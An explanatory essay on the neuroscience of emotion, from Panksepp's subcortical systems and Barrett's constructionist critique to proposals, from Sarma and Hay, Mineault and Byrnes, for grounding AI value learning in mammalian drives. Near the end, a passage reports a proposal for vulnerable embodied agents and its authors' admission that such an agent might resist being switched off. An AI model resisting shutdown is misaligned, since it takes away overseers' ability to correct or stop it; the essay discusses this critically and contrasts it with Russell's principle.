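Panksepp and others applied the same method across the brain. The current carries no information, yet it sets off complete, organised behaviour at certain subcortical sites. Experimenters then check whether the animal will press a lever to start or stop the current, and whether it returns to the place where it received the current. Stimulation deep in the brain needs the least current to reward or punish the animal, and Panksepp knew of no consistent evidence that stimulating a small area of the neocortex strongly rewards or punishes it. As a further check, he used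 the chirps that rats make when tickled, which at about 50 kHz are too high for people to hear. Rats would also stimulate themselves at every site where stimulation produced these chirps.

Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger worked out in cats how the parts of the RAGE circuit depend on one another. Stimulating the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the PAG could provoke an aggressive response. The response from the amygdala disappeared if they destroyed the relevant part of either the hypothalamus or the PAG. The response from the hypothalamus depended on the PAG but not the amygdala, and that from the PAG depended on neither of the others. Cats with small lesions in what they called the "hissing zone" of the PAG no longer hissed at a dog or attacked it.

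The best evidence for several negative emotional systems comes from the effects of drugs. Benzodiazepines, a class of tranquilliser, reduce fear in animals but do little for separation distress. Very low doses of opioids calm separation distress but are less effective against fear. Because each type of drug works better on a different emotion, the results are hard to explain with a single "feeling bad" system that some drugs dampen more than others.

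Panksepp became interested in opioids after noticing that addicts in withdrawal resemble people whose relationships have broken down. His group then found that small doses of morphine soothed crying puppies. He later predicted that sadness in people would involve low opioid activity, and he regarded a 2003 brain-imaging study by Zubieta and colleagues as confirmation.

These methods are less useful for working out how many distinct feelings there are. A rat that avoids a cage where it received a current may have felt fear, rage, or something English has no word for. Panksepp accepted that it is easier to use the tests to sort feelings into good and bad than to identify them. Rats can tell stimulation of the hypothalamus from stimulation of the septal region, and animals can tell morphine from cocaine, so their inner states differ in more than whether they are good or bad. But Davis and Montag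 concede that nobody can yet be sure how many distinct primary feelings there are.

SEEKING fits the list especially poorly. *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology* points out that its main dopamine areas are included mainly because animals will learn almost any behaviour to stimulate them, and less because stimulating them produces a distinctive behaviour. Panksepp himself linked dopamine to the eager pursuit of all kinds of rewards. SEEKING may therefore be a component of many motives, including several of the other six.

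### Living without a cortex

If primary emotions are subcortical, they should survive the loss of the cortex. MacLean's hamsters played and reared young without a neocortex, which suggested that these emotions do survive, and work on rats supports this. Davis and Montag describe a review by Ian Whishaw of rats that lost their cortex soon after birth. They grew to nearly normal weight, groomed themselves and played as much as other rats. Six of eight females raised their litters successfully. The rats could also learn from a bad experience. After a resident rat attacked them as intruders, they froze when they met it again in the same cage.

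Panksepp's group found that rats without a cortex were as keen to play as intact rats, though they pinned their partners less often and for less time, probably because of clumsiness and reduced sensitivity to touch. He also asked 16 graduate students to watch a pair of young rats for half an hour and decide which one had no cortex. Most chose the wrong rat. Much smaller lesions in the parafascicular thalamus had a greater effect on play, reducing pinning by 73% and making the rats less inclined to start a game.

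Comparable evidence from people is rarer and harder to interpret. Bjorn Merker reviewed cases of children born without a cerebral cortex, who smile, laugh, fuss and cry in ways that suit the situation. Antonio Damasio and colleagues described Patient B., whose encephalitis destroyed the insula and amygdala on both sides of his brain, along with much nearby cortex. His wife and the research team agreed that he still had a full range of emotions.

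So the behaviour can survive without the cortex. But the rats did best when the surgery took place soon after birth, when a brain has more scope to reorganise, and Patient B. kept a good deal of his cortex. None of these cases shows that the cortex plays no part in emotion when it is present. The behaviour is also uncertain evidence of feeling. One of the 13 experts who replied to *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, noted that electrical stimulation can produce all the outward signs of anger from a brainstem surgically cut off from the forebrain; whether such a brainstem feels anger is unknown.

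Panksepp mentions a study that complicates the smoker's case more directly. Naqvi and colleagues (2007) found that damage to the insula, which is part of the cortex, could eliminate the urge to smoke without a comparable loss of the desire to eat. Even if the smoker's craving draws on an innate SEEKING system, that system may need the cortex to produce a craving for cigarettes.

### Stimulating people

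Unlike rats, people can describe how a current makes them feel. Doctors sometimes stimulate deep structures in patients' brains, and Panksepp collected the patients' reports. Currents at different subcortical sites have produced acute sadness, panic, and laughter with real amusement. Stimulating the PAG can cause intense feelings that fade quickly when the current stops. By contrast, when Panksepp had most of his own neocortex stimulated with magnetic pulses from outside the skull, he noticed only mild effects on his mood.

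These reports are good evidence that subcortical stimulation can cause strong feelings in people, but it is less clear whether those feelings match the animal systems. In 2022 Josef Parvizi and colleagues described a patient with electrodes near the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region where stimulation makes animals attack. The current caused profound shame, sadness and fear but no anger, although the patient should have felt rage if the region did the same job in people. Shame is especially hard to explain because Panksepp's scheme places it at the tertiary level. A defender could reply that the current had spread to other circuits, or that the patient's cortex had turned a raw feeling into shame, but allowing such explanations would let the theory fit almost any report.

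*Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes a similar mismatch in the amygdala, which popular accounts treat as the brain's fear centre. Two people felt euphoria when doctors stimulated parts of it, one on the right at 3 volts and the other on the left at 2 volts. One of them also saw vivid imaginary scenes, including a green landscape that he badly wanted to visit. Panksepp had already warned that the amygdala is not a prime site for producing feelings. Even so, the effect of electrical stimulation in a human brain seems to vary with the exact site, the voltage and the person.

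### Barrett's alternative

Barrett's 2006 paper, *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?*, reviewed brain imaging and bodily measures such as heart rate and found no consistent pattern for each emotion. She proposed that people use concepts to turn simpler pleasant or unpleasant feelings into fear, anger or sadness.

Her later theory of constructed emotion is more radical. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida distinguish a category, such as anger, from an instance of it, such as one person's anger on one occasion. Instances of the same category need not share any physical feature. A dandelion can be food in a salad and a weed in a garden, and Barrett and Lida think emotions depend on purpose and situation in the same way. In this theory, the brain continually plans for what the body will need and uses past experience to give meaning to incoming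 signals. Even pleasantness, a raw ingredient in her earlier theory, is now something the brain works out.

A single emotion can therefore accompany many behaviours. A frightened rat may freeze, run away or fight, depending on where it is and what is threatening it. So a circuit for freezing is not a circuit for fear, even if many frightened rats freeze.

In a 2007 reply to Panksepp, Barrett and colleagues also objected that the effects of stimulation depend on context. In a well-known example from 1968, Elliot Valenstein and colleagues found sites in the hypothalamus where a current made rats eat. When they took the food away and kept stimulating, many of the rats began to drink or gnaw instead. This is evidence against the idea that the sites belonged to a hunger circuit. It may be weaker evidence against Panksepp's view, because a general SEEKING system should respond to whatever is available,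 but that defence requires making SEEKING even broader.

The imaging evidence has mostly supported Barrett. In 2012 Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and others pooled the results of many studies in *The brain basis of emotion*. They found little evidence that any emotion consistently and specifically corresponds to a single brain region. The same interacting regions were active across a range of emotions, and they are also involved in mental processes unrelated to emotion.

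Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the short list of basic emotions on different grounds. He classifies emotions by the rewards and punishments involved and by the actions available. He also objects that a fixed pattern of action, such as reflexive flight, doesn't need an emotional state to produce it. In his view, emotions matter when an animal can learn different ways of getting or avoiding something.

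### Panksepp's replies

Panksepp answered in 2007 that Barrett had relied on the weakest kind of evidence. Functional MRI, the most common method of brain imaging, measures small changes over a few seconds in people who have to lie still and so can't sob or lash out. He also expected it to miss circuits that are slow and tightly interwoven, as many subcortical ones are. He trusted PET more, an older method that records over minutes, so people can work up a strong emotion first. In one PET study by Damasio and colleagues, people relived emotional episodes from their own lives. Sadness, happiness, anger and fear produced different patterns of activity below the cortex, while blood flow fell in many cortical regions.

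He also thought that an animal with only good and bad feelings would be at a disadvantage. Thirst makes an animal look for water before it is dangerously dehydrated, while a merely bad feeling would not lead it to drink instead of eat.

Panksepp has the stronger argument about whether the circuits exist. Experimenters can cut them, stimulate them or calm them with a drug, so a scanner's failure to find them is weak evidence against them. His reply does less to connect the circuits with human emotions. Lesions in cats can't show that a person's anger about a tax bill is RAGE plus thoughts about tax. The drug experiments are a problem for the theory that every emotion is built from two raw feelings, but Barrett no longer holds that theory.

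In *Cognitive Conceptualism* (2008), Panksepp complained that Barrett and colleagues had misrepresented him, and repeated that raw feeling is one aspect of the activity of instinctive networks. By then he and Barrett disagreed less than it sounded. He had accepted that the circuits overlap a great deal, that most everyday emotions mix feeling with learning and thought, and that people construct much of their emotional lives from inherited tools, but he insisted that feelings are built into those tools.

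### Circuits without feelings

LeDoux denies this. According to a commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self*, he and Richard Brown hold that an emotion requires higher-order thought, including some representation of oneself. On this view, a threatened rat has an active "defensive survival circuit", which is not the same as fear. The commentary objects that this goes too far, given how similar the circuits are in all mammals. But LeDoux can accept the similarity and still ask whether activity in the circuits is enough for an emotion.

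Panksepp's main argument was that rewards and punishments are normally conscious in people, so it would be strange if the same circuits operated unconsciously in rats. He added that nobody had shown human rewards and punishments to be typically unconscious. However, there is some evidence that emotional reactions can happen without awareness. The Transmitter mentions a study in which faces flashed too briefly to notice changed how much of a pleasant drink people consumed. This single result weakens the inference from a changed choice to a conscious feeling, though it doesn't show that rats feel nothing.

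The distinction matters in medicine. Another of The Transmitter's experts, who had turned to studying rats after working with split-brain patients in the 1970s, argued that researchers had failed to find better treatments for anxiety because they tested drugs by their effects on animal behaviour. People go to a therapist because they feel bad, and a drug that stops a rat from freezing may not change how a person feels. A value learner that inferred people's wishes from their heart rates or flinches could make the same mistake.

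### A puff of air to the eye

Karl Deisseroth's group at Stanford compared emotional responses in people and mice by blowing short puffs of air at their eyes (Kauvar, Richman and colleagues, 2025, *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience in humans and mice*). Each puff caused a quick blink and then a longer, partial closing of the eye. People called the puffs unpleasant. Under ketamine, an anaesthetic that at lower doses makes people feel detached, they still blinked and knew that a puff had come, but the longer closing shrank and most of the unpleasantness disappeared. The drug had the same effects on the eyes of mice.

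The team recorded brain activity from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and from thousands of neurons in mice. In both species, a signal from the puff spread across the brain almost at once, followed by a slower pattern of activity. Ketamine shortened the slower activity but didn't affect the initial signal.

The slower activity in mice added up across puffs and faded between them. In a simplified model, the activity left t seconds after a puff is proportional to exp(−t/τ), where the time constant τ sets how long it lasts. Suppose puffs come five seconds apart and each adds one unit. If τ is 10 seconds, 61% of a unit is left when the next puff arrives, and the peaks build up towards 2.5 units. If τ is 2 seconds, only 8% is left and the peaks barely exceed one unit. Kauvar and colleagues reproduced ketamine's effect by changing τ alone. Changing the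 strength of the puff's signal, or how fast it spread, did not fit the data.

Only 14 patients completed the full procedure, and the team analysed the brain recordings of the seven whose later eye closure fell under ketamine and recovered afterwards. Selecting patients this way is sensible when looking for the brain activity behind an effect, but it can't show how common the effect is.

The experiment supports Panksepp's view that people and mice share much of the brain machinery behind feelings. It fits his anatomical account less well, because the slow activity involved much of the brain and lasted longer in frontal cortex than in many subcortical regions. Rats without a cortex still show much of their normal emotional behaviour, but the responses to the puffs suggest that an intact cortex takes part. The experiment used only one kind of unpleasant stimulus, so it can't settle whether there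 are seven basic feelings, two or none. The mechanism may not be specific to emotion, since ketamine also shortened the response of mice to a neutral tone.

Researchers disagree about whether the puffs caused an emotion. According to The Transmitter, some would say they did, because the resulting state was unpleasant, arousing and persistent and affected more than one behaviour. Others would call it an "affective state" and keep "emotion" for cases in which the person interprets what is happening. One expert thought a puff would rarely cause an emotion, "unless I become angry at you for puffing air into my eye".

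The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck—and how to move it forward* proposes studying how animals infer danger while leaving aside whether they are conscious of it. Its author recalls being frightened of a school bully in the street but not in class, and of the bully's house even when he wasn't there. Rodents can make similar inferences. In one type of experiment, an animal learns that two neutral signals go together, and then that one of them predicts something unpleasant. It comes to treat the other signal as a threat too, although nothing bad has ever followed it. The author's laboratory found that this depends on a representation in the medial prefrontal cortex, which coordinates simpler associations in the amygdala. An inherited defensive system and a learned model of the world work together in this case, as we would expect from both Panksepp's and Barrett's theories.

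### From circuits to a list of drives

The two sides agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. Panksepp noted that Barrett left open the possibility that his systems control animal behaviour, and LeDoux accepts that there are circuits for defence. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* reports that most researchers now accept emotions in animals, in the sense of reactions that prepare the body to act, and disagree mainly about feelings. A designer can therefore reasonably assume that people inherit circuits for defence, attack, exploration, sex, care of the young, attachment and play. The list should also include hunger, thirst, pain, sleep and the need to keep warm. These are all jobs that the brain does, and adding or removing some would not much weaken the idea.

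The designer can't assume that each job has its own emotion word. If the smoker says she is anxious, she may be afraid of something, missing someone or short of nicotine. An assistant that translated "anxious" into FEAR might tell her that the house is locked when she would rather hear from her sister. Panksepp's list is more useful as a set of hypotheses. If she smokes more after her sister moves away, one possible reason is separation distress, in which case a phone call should help more than a new lock.

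Knowing a person's innate drives would be useful if it helped predict her choices, but the experiments with electrodes, drugs and lesions don't test whether it does. Panksepp thought that the systems begin with almost no fixed objects and acquire them through experience. The same SEEKING system could lead one person to pursue cigarettes and another to pursue crosswords, so an AI system would still have to learn what each of them wants from what they say and do. Some AI researchers have nonetheless proposed the seven systems as a starting point for an AI system's model of human values.

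## Mammalian values as a starting point for an AI system

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed mammalian values as a starting point for an AI system in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017). They divided human values into three components: values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the first component, they drew on Panksepp's list, whose scientific standing is disputed. They were writing about value learners far more capable than people.

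Sarma and Hay proposed mammalian values as a *prior*, an assumption the learner starts with and revises as it observes people, rather than as a full account of what people care about. Without a prior, an inverse reinforcement learner would have to treat it as a serious possibility that people enjoy being burned. The proposal is compatible with people also valuing chess and honest government, since the learner should pick up those values by observation.

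They also hoped the shared part would help resolve disagreements. They distinguished a person's position from the value underneath it, using the example of two people choosing a restaurant. Suppose a man wants to go to a steakhouse and a woman wants to go to a noodle bar. If he wants a quiet table and she is short of money, a quiet, cheap café may suit them both. If many conflicts over values are like this one, a system that understood the underlying values could settle them.

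### What a head start is worth

The main practical claim is that a better prior lets a system learn from fewer examples. A system that acts while still learning would then do less harm.

A household robot has to learn whether the family's dog is a companion or food. It notices that the dog has a name, sleeps on the sofa, and so on. Suppose each observation is three times as likely if the dog is a companion as if it is food. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds on "companion" by three, so starting odds of O become O × 3ⁿ after n observations. To be 99% sure, the robot needs odds of 99 to 1.

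| Starting odds on "companion" | Starting probability | Observations needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 in favour | 90% | 3 |
| Even | 50% | 5 |
| 9 to 1 against | 10% | 7 |
| Zero | 0% | Never |

In this example, prior odds of 9 to 1 are equivalent to two observations that each multiply the odds by 3. The robot therefore needs three observations instead of five if the prior favors the right hypothesis, and seven if it favors the wrong one. If the prior is right with probability q, the robot needs 3q + 7(1 − q) observations on average, which is fewer than five whenever q is above one half and 3.4 when q is 90%. Even a rather unreliable science of motivation would therefore speed up learning on average.

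The average doesn't show when the mistakes happen, though. A robot with the wrong prior starts out 90% sure that the dog is food, and needs two observations just to become undecided. If the family asks for dinner in the first hour, the robot could act on its mistake before it has learned enough to correct it. The case for safety therefore depends on the prior being right, or at least on the robot avoiding drastic actions until it has seen more.

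A prior of zero is worse because no evidence can correct it. Panksepp's list, for example, leaves out social dominance. A value learner that treated the list as complete would give no probability to the possibility that someone wants status for its own sake, and would keep explaining her behaviour as play or rage however long it observed her. The designer should leave some probability for motives that aren't on any existing list.

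It is also unclear which label the mammalian prior favours in this example. CARE might favour "companion" and hunger "food", and families with the same drives treat dogs differently in different places. The useful prior here is about culture, the third component, which is much harder to specify. Rigoli and Lennon (2025) write in *Cultural Incentive Learning* that research on values has so far neglected the psychological mechanisms by which culture shapes them.

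The three-to-one figure also depends on the robot knowing the planner, meaning how the family's wants lead to the family's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that without any assumption about the planner, both answers fit the behaviour equally well. Each observation then multiplies the odds by one, so they stay at their prior value.

Mammalian values may be most useful for ruling out the anti-rational reading of a smoker's behavior, in which she consistently acts against her own values. If the learner assumes that she likes food and warmth, dislikes pain, and makes all her choices with the same planner, it can reject this reading, because an anti-rational person would starve herself and put her hand on the stove. But the learner can't determine from a few known drives whether to favor her craving or her worry about her health, since both plausibly draw on drives that other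 mammals have.

Nobody appears to have tested the proposal directly by comparing how many mistakes two value learners make when one starts with the mammalian prior and the other, otherwise identical, starts with a neutral prior. The gain from the mammalian prior is probably smaller now than it looked in 2017, because a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has already learned that people fear pain and love their children, as well as a good deal about other mammals, such as dogs.

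### Which steps need a layered brain

The argument is that people share values with other mammals because they share brain circuits with them. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) give a cautious version in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, where they propose that human values may be grounded in emotions and that, if other mammals share the mechanisms of emotion, this suggests a way to divide up our values. This step assumes that drives are conserved across species, but it doesn't require motivation to be layered. It also isn't specific to mammals, since the same paper notes that insects and vertebrates share many of the chemical systems behind motivation.

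The weakness of starting from mammalian values is that drives don't fully determine what a person values. A circuit for parental care may explain why a mother wants her son to do well, but not why she wants him to be a dentist. Shared drives only narrow the range of values an AI system should consider.

A second step does depend on the brain being layered. Sarma and Hay's first two components correspond to parts of the brain only if subcortical structures supply emotion and the cortex supplies cognition. Anatomy and some evidence about where rewards come from both count against such a clean split. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of how neuroscience might make AI safer, describes how songbirds learn to sing. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note comes out better than expected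 and fire less when it comes out worse. Cortical areas that helped to learn the tutor's song compute the comparison and pass the result down to older circuits, so the cortex helps determine what counts as a reward. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may acquire a taste for money or for a style of art in a similar way.

A designer could drop this second step and keep most of the proposal, because the prior requires a list of common drives but not their locations in the brain.

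The restaurant argument doesn't depend on layers either. It requires that people want compatible things and disagree only about how to get them. But shared drives can also cause conflict, as when both diners want the last free table. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025), a related and more recent proposal, would define human values as whatever preferences people evolved to have. These include conflicting ones, such as each person's wish for all the money in the local bank vaults, and the evolved compromises that stop people from taking it. Dearnaley also thinks evolved moral intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes. They firmly rule out killing everyone but leave several answers open on many other questions.

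The smoker's position is that she wants cigarettes. If her underlying want is to calm down, the assistant might suggest a walk, much as it might find the couple a third restaurant. If her body wants nicotine, a walk won't satisfy her. Dearnaley discusses a similar problem with sugar and fat, which people evolved to like when both were scarce. He concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't settle whether an AI system should respect such a taste. For cases with no easy fix, he falls back on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This is an appeal to reflective values, which the assistant needs once knowing the smoker's drives no longer helps.

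### The authors' doubts and a second version

Sarma and Hay soon qualified their proposal. In a call for replication written with Adam Safron, they described the three components as "simply one possible framing of the problem". They wanted to identify "linchpin" findings, which would raise or lower confidence in a whole body of work. With Barrett's doubts in mind, they first suggested the research behind theories of emotion. Repeating experiments can't settle every such dispute, so they also proposed that experts debate the main controversies in workshops or structured rounds of questioning. The 2018 paper called replication the most immediate next step and announced a public project to collect candidate studies.

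That paper also offered a different division:

- reward systems that all mammals share, meaning Panksepp's seven and perhaps curiosity and the acquisition of skills
- reward systems with specifically human elaborations, such as belonging to a family or group, telling stories and giving gifts
- the products of people's deliberation about their values, over several thousand years of culture

This is an improvement because "human cognition", the second component in the original version, is an ability, and we learn little about what someone wants from knowing that she can reason. Its replacement is a kind of motivation, so the first two components are no longer divided into feeling and thinking.

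The third part still mixes reflective values with unexamined customs. It includes the smoker's wish to quit, if she arrived at it by thinking, and also the old custom of offering guests a cigarette, which many people followed without thinking about it. A value learner looking for reflective values would have to separate the two, and a label that covers both doesn't help.

### Recovering the brain's reward function

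Mineault and colleagues discuss Sarma and Hay's proposal as part of a wider project to infer the brain's *loss functions*. A loss function is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, like a reward function with the sign reversed. They hope that developers could examine human motives, build the helpful ones into AI systems, and leave out others, such as aggression and the pursuit of power.

Giving an AI system mammalian drives is a different use of the science from the one in the dog example, where the robot needed to know what the family wanted. Wanting those things itself would not have helped it find out. An assistant should know that people get angry, but it doesn't need to get angry itself. Sarma and his co-authors had both uses in mind, since they also favoured building AI systems that resemble the human mind. Copying drives requires someone to choose which ones to copy, and the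 mammalian list isn't enough to make that choice because it includes both RAGE and CARE.

Mineault and colleagues examined three ways to identify the brain's goals. One is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which ends up most like a brain. But networks trained for different goals can match the brain equally well. In one comparison, networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how the brains of people who spoke only English responded to podcasts. In vision, the scores on nine sets of brain data had barely risen in six years. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem seems to apply to brain data too, because a good match to the data doesn't reveal the goal.

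A second approach uses dopamine. On the standard account, many dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the gap between what an animal expected and what it got. If V(s) is the long-run value the animal expects in state s, r is the reward it receives, s′ is the next state and β is the discount factor, the error is

δ = r + βV(s′) − V(s).

A researcher who can measure δ and estimate V can therefore compute the reward as r = δ + V(s) − βV(s′). If the estimate of V is off by g(s), the inferred reward will be off by g(s) − βg(s′). This error has the same form as the benign ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

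Dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal, and their signals vary with the animal's internal state and over time. Even a perfect recording of them would recover only the reward that a smoker's brain learns from, which very likely includes reward from cigarettes. It would not show whether she is glad to have learned from it.

The remaining approach is to catalogue ancient drives, as Sarma and Hay wanted. Mineault and colleagues recommend comparing the brains of different mammals to find shared drives. They warn that little is known about how the brain encodes most innate rewards, especially social ones such as affection. Many studies of reward in people use simple gambling games, which reveal little about what people want from their families. Existing inverse reinforcement learning methods also work only for small problems, under assumptions that probably don't hold for people.

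Mammalian values may be most useful to a value learner for what they show about the form of human rewards. A standard reward function gives an outcome the same number every time, but many innate rewards are *homeostatic*, meaning that they depend on how far the body is from its ideal state. Suppose a thirsty man is six units short of water, each glass supplies three, and the reward for a glass is the reduction in the square of his distance from the ideal. The first glass reduces that square from 36 to 9, a reward of 27. The second reduces it from 9 to 0, a reward of 9. A third would leave him three units over, for a reward of −9. A learner that expected a fixed reward for water would see him accept two glasses and refuse the third, and might attribute the refusal to irrationality. Food works somewhat differently because the body can store fat, and rewards also change with age and company.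 A prior that included these facts could prevent some errors without assuming that motivation is layered or that there is a particular number of basic emotions.

### From a list of drives to agents with needs

Safron's later work moved away from the list. *Mammalian Value Systems* treated an agent's values as something to specify separately from its intelligence. *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022), which he wrote with Hay and others, argues that the two are entangled in agents that act to reduce their prediction errors. As such an agent repeatedly chooses actions and learns its preferences, it should settle into "value cores", stable states it keeps trying to return to. On this account, values are habits of the whole system, with no separate layer underneath.

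Like Sarma and Hay, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) start from feeling, but in much simpler animals. They recast goals and values in terms of movement towards or away from things, and compare their model with evidence from a simple laboratory organism. This is close to the approach proposed in the 2018 paper, which was to study simple creatures such as the nematode worm, with its 302 neurons, alongside human psychology.

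*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani, et al., 2025), which Safron also co-wrote, is more ambitious. It suggests building agents that can be damaged, can die, and have to keep themselves going. Such an agent would benefit from increasing its *empowerment*, the range of future states it can bring about. Because other agents can widen or narrow that range, it might come to look after them too. Care would then result from having a vulnerable body in a shared world, without designers having to copy a CARE circuit from rats.

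The cited evidence only partly supports this. In one set of simulations, two agents each had to keep their internal state in balance to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's state did not help it, so vulnerability alone did not produce care. They helped only when the partner's imbalance counted as part of their own drive. In another simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move more freely, but the designers had included the pet's states in what the agent tracked. In both cases the designers had connected the agents in advance, which looks a good deal like giving them an innate social drive.

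Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent built to preserve itself might resist being switched off, but they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. By contrast, the earlier 2017 call for replication quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself. The smoker's shopping assistant could follow that principle and still learn a lot about her drives.

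## A two-part model of innate drives and learned goals

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has tried to explain how innate drives lead to goals that no gene could specify, such as paying off a credit card. His model divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which acquires its content during a person's lifetime, and a *steering subsystem*, whose circuits the genome specifies. The model has no short list of drives like Panksepp's, but unlike Sarma and Hay's proposal, it includes a mechanism leading from the drives of a mammal to the wants of a particular person.

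Much of the model is speculative. Adam Marblestone has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he describes the model sympathetically but calls it "far from validated in its details".

### Two subsystems

The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Byrnes holds that it learns from scratch, meaning that early in life its outputs are as useless as those of a neural network with random weights, and they improve with experience. Genes still determine its initial structure, including its learning algorithms, which regions connect to which, and how fast each one learns.

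The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some of its circuits produce behaviour directly. Mice, for example, seem to have one that makes them run when it detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird of prey. Other circuits send training signals, including reward, to the learning subsystem, and these are the source of innate drives. Byrnes compares the circuits to the part of a tax program that lists special cases, because each one deals with a different problem.

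This would explain how similar brains learn such different things. The same program can learn chess or Go, depending on the rewards and data it gets. In Byrnes's deliberately simple example, the cortex runs much the same algorithms in a squirrel and a person, but the brainstem rewards burying nuts in the squirrel and high social status in the person.

Three components interact whenever someone thinks about what to do.

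| Component | Proposed location | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Thought generator | Mainly the cortex | Produces a thought, such as a memory, a plan or a decision to stand up, within the limits of what the person perceives and believes |
| Thought assessors | Mainly the striatum and amygdala | Predict, from the current thought, the signals that the steering subsystem is about to send |
| Steering subsystem | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Combines these predictions with information from the body and its own senses, triggers reactions, and rates the thought as good or bad |

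Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of thought assessors. One predicts a thought's *valence*, the brain's overall rating of it as good or bad. Others predict goosebumps, tears, a sweet taste and so on.

### How a person comes to want to be out of debt

Suppose the smoker has a large credit card debt, and at first the thought of it hardly bothers her. Then a debt collector calls and shouts at her. Circuits in her steering subsystem respond to the loud, angry voice by making her tense and miserable. These circuits don't represent money or interest rates, but her cortex does. Because she is thinking about the debt during the call, her thought assessors start to associate that thought with the reaction.

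In a simplified version, an assessor's prediction V moves a fraction α of the way towards the valence v that actually follows:

V ← V + α(v − V).

If each call has a valence of −10 and α is 0.3, her predicted valence for thoughts of the debt goes from 0 to −3 after one call, −5.1 after two and −6.6 after three. Soon an unopened envelope from the bank makes her feel ill. The steering subsystem has no information of its own about envelopes, so it uses the prediction as the actual valence. It can override a prediction when it has such information, for instance from a burnt hand.

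The goal appears when her cortex produces the thought of clearing the debt by March; before that, she only feels bad about it. She associates clearing the debt with an end to the calls and with her sister's approval, so her assessors predict relief and pleasure, and the thought gets a positive valence. A thought with a positive valence persists, can control her muscles, and leads to further thoughts, such as asking for Saturday shifts, while a thought with a negative valence gives way to another one.

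She may picture the shifts, then her lost Saturdays, then the shifts again. Byrnes argues that people have to compare complex plans by considering them one at a time, because each plan is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex and two such patterns would interfere with each other. Recordings from the hippocampus of rats fit this view, since rats at a fork in a maze seem to imagine one route and then the other.

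The goal may outlast the circumstances that produced it, and she may still take pride in owing nothing years after the last call. Byrnes doubts that the brain draws a deep distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means, because a thought with a high valence has the same effects either way.

Her goal requires both the learning subsystem, which supplies the concept of debt, and the steering subsystem, which supplies the reactions that made debt matter to her. Byrnes therefore compares them to two gears in one machine and warns against treating them as two agents with competing aims. The steering subsystem does not represent the future, and the learning subsystem cannot sustain a thought that the steering subsystem rates as very bad.

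### Why innate does not mean base

In Byrnes's model, all motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, including compassion and the sense of fairness. Byrnes therefore thinks it is a mistake to assign the smoker's craving to the steering subsystem and her wish to quit to the learning subsystem. He thinks the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins makes this mistake by contrasting an "old brain" with a "new brain".

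Byrnes gives the example of someone on hunger strike for freedom. Her hunger has an innate source, but we can also ask why she cares about freedom and not about, say, ironing banknotes. If she answers that freedom leads to something else, we can ask why she cares about that, until we reach something that simply feels good or bad to her. Byrnes argues that only an innate drive can end this chain of questions. He adds that if MuZero, a program that learned to play board games from rewards, always received a reward of zero, it would act at random forever rather than start to care about justice.

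These arguments show that values need some source of reward, but not that each value has its own drive. People might learn to care about fairness because it wins them approval, and Byrnes traces much rule-following to a drive for approval. He also points to sociopaths who understand ethics well enough to pass a test but aren't moved by it. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes partly from people he has known, and sociopaths may differ from other people in upbringing as well as in drives.

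Animal experiments give firmer evidence that some social motives are innate. Small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus organise parenting as well as aggression. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animals to seek company. If the steering subsystem contains social drives, it is also less surprising that the patient felt shame when doctors stimulated the hypothalamus, an awkward case for Panksepp. But a theory that allows for many unidentified drives could accommodate almost any feeling the stimulation produced.

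If a smoker's craving and her wish to quit both come from innate drives, Byrnes has to explain why only the craving feels foreign to her. He proposes that when people think about themselves and their plans, they also tend to imagine how they look to others, which triggers social feelings such as pride. Quitting therefore appeals to the smoker when she is making long-term plans, and she may throw away her lighter to help her future self. Thinking of herself as a smoker brings no comparable reward from nicotine. This hypothesis is about why reflective values feel the way they do, and it doesn't settle whether they deserve more weight.

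### Why this is not the triune brain

Byrnes admits that his steering subsystem resembles MacLean's reptilian brain and that his learning subsystem resembles MacLean's other two brains. But he sorts brain parts by whether they learn from scratch, regardless of when they evolved. The basal ganglia, which MacLean called reptilian, therefore belong mostly to the learning subsystem, and the hypothalamus, which popular versions of MacLean's theory place in the emotional brain, belongs to the steering subsystem.

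He thinks both subsystems are at least half a billion years old, because the earliest vertebrates already had a hypothalamus and a simple pallium. Fruit flies seem to have a similar division. Smell signals go both to the mushroom body, where flies learn associations, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses.

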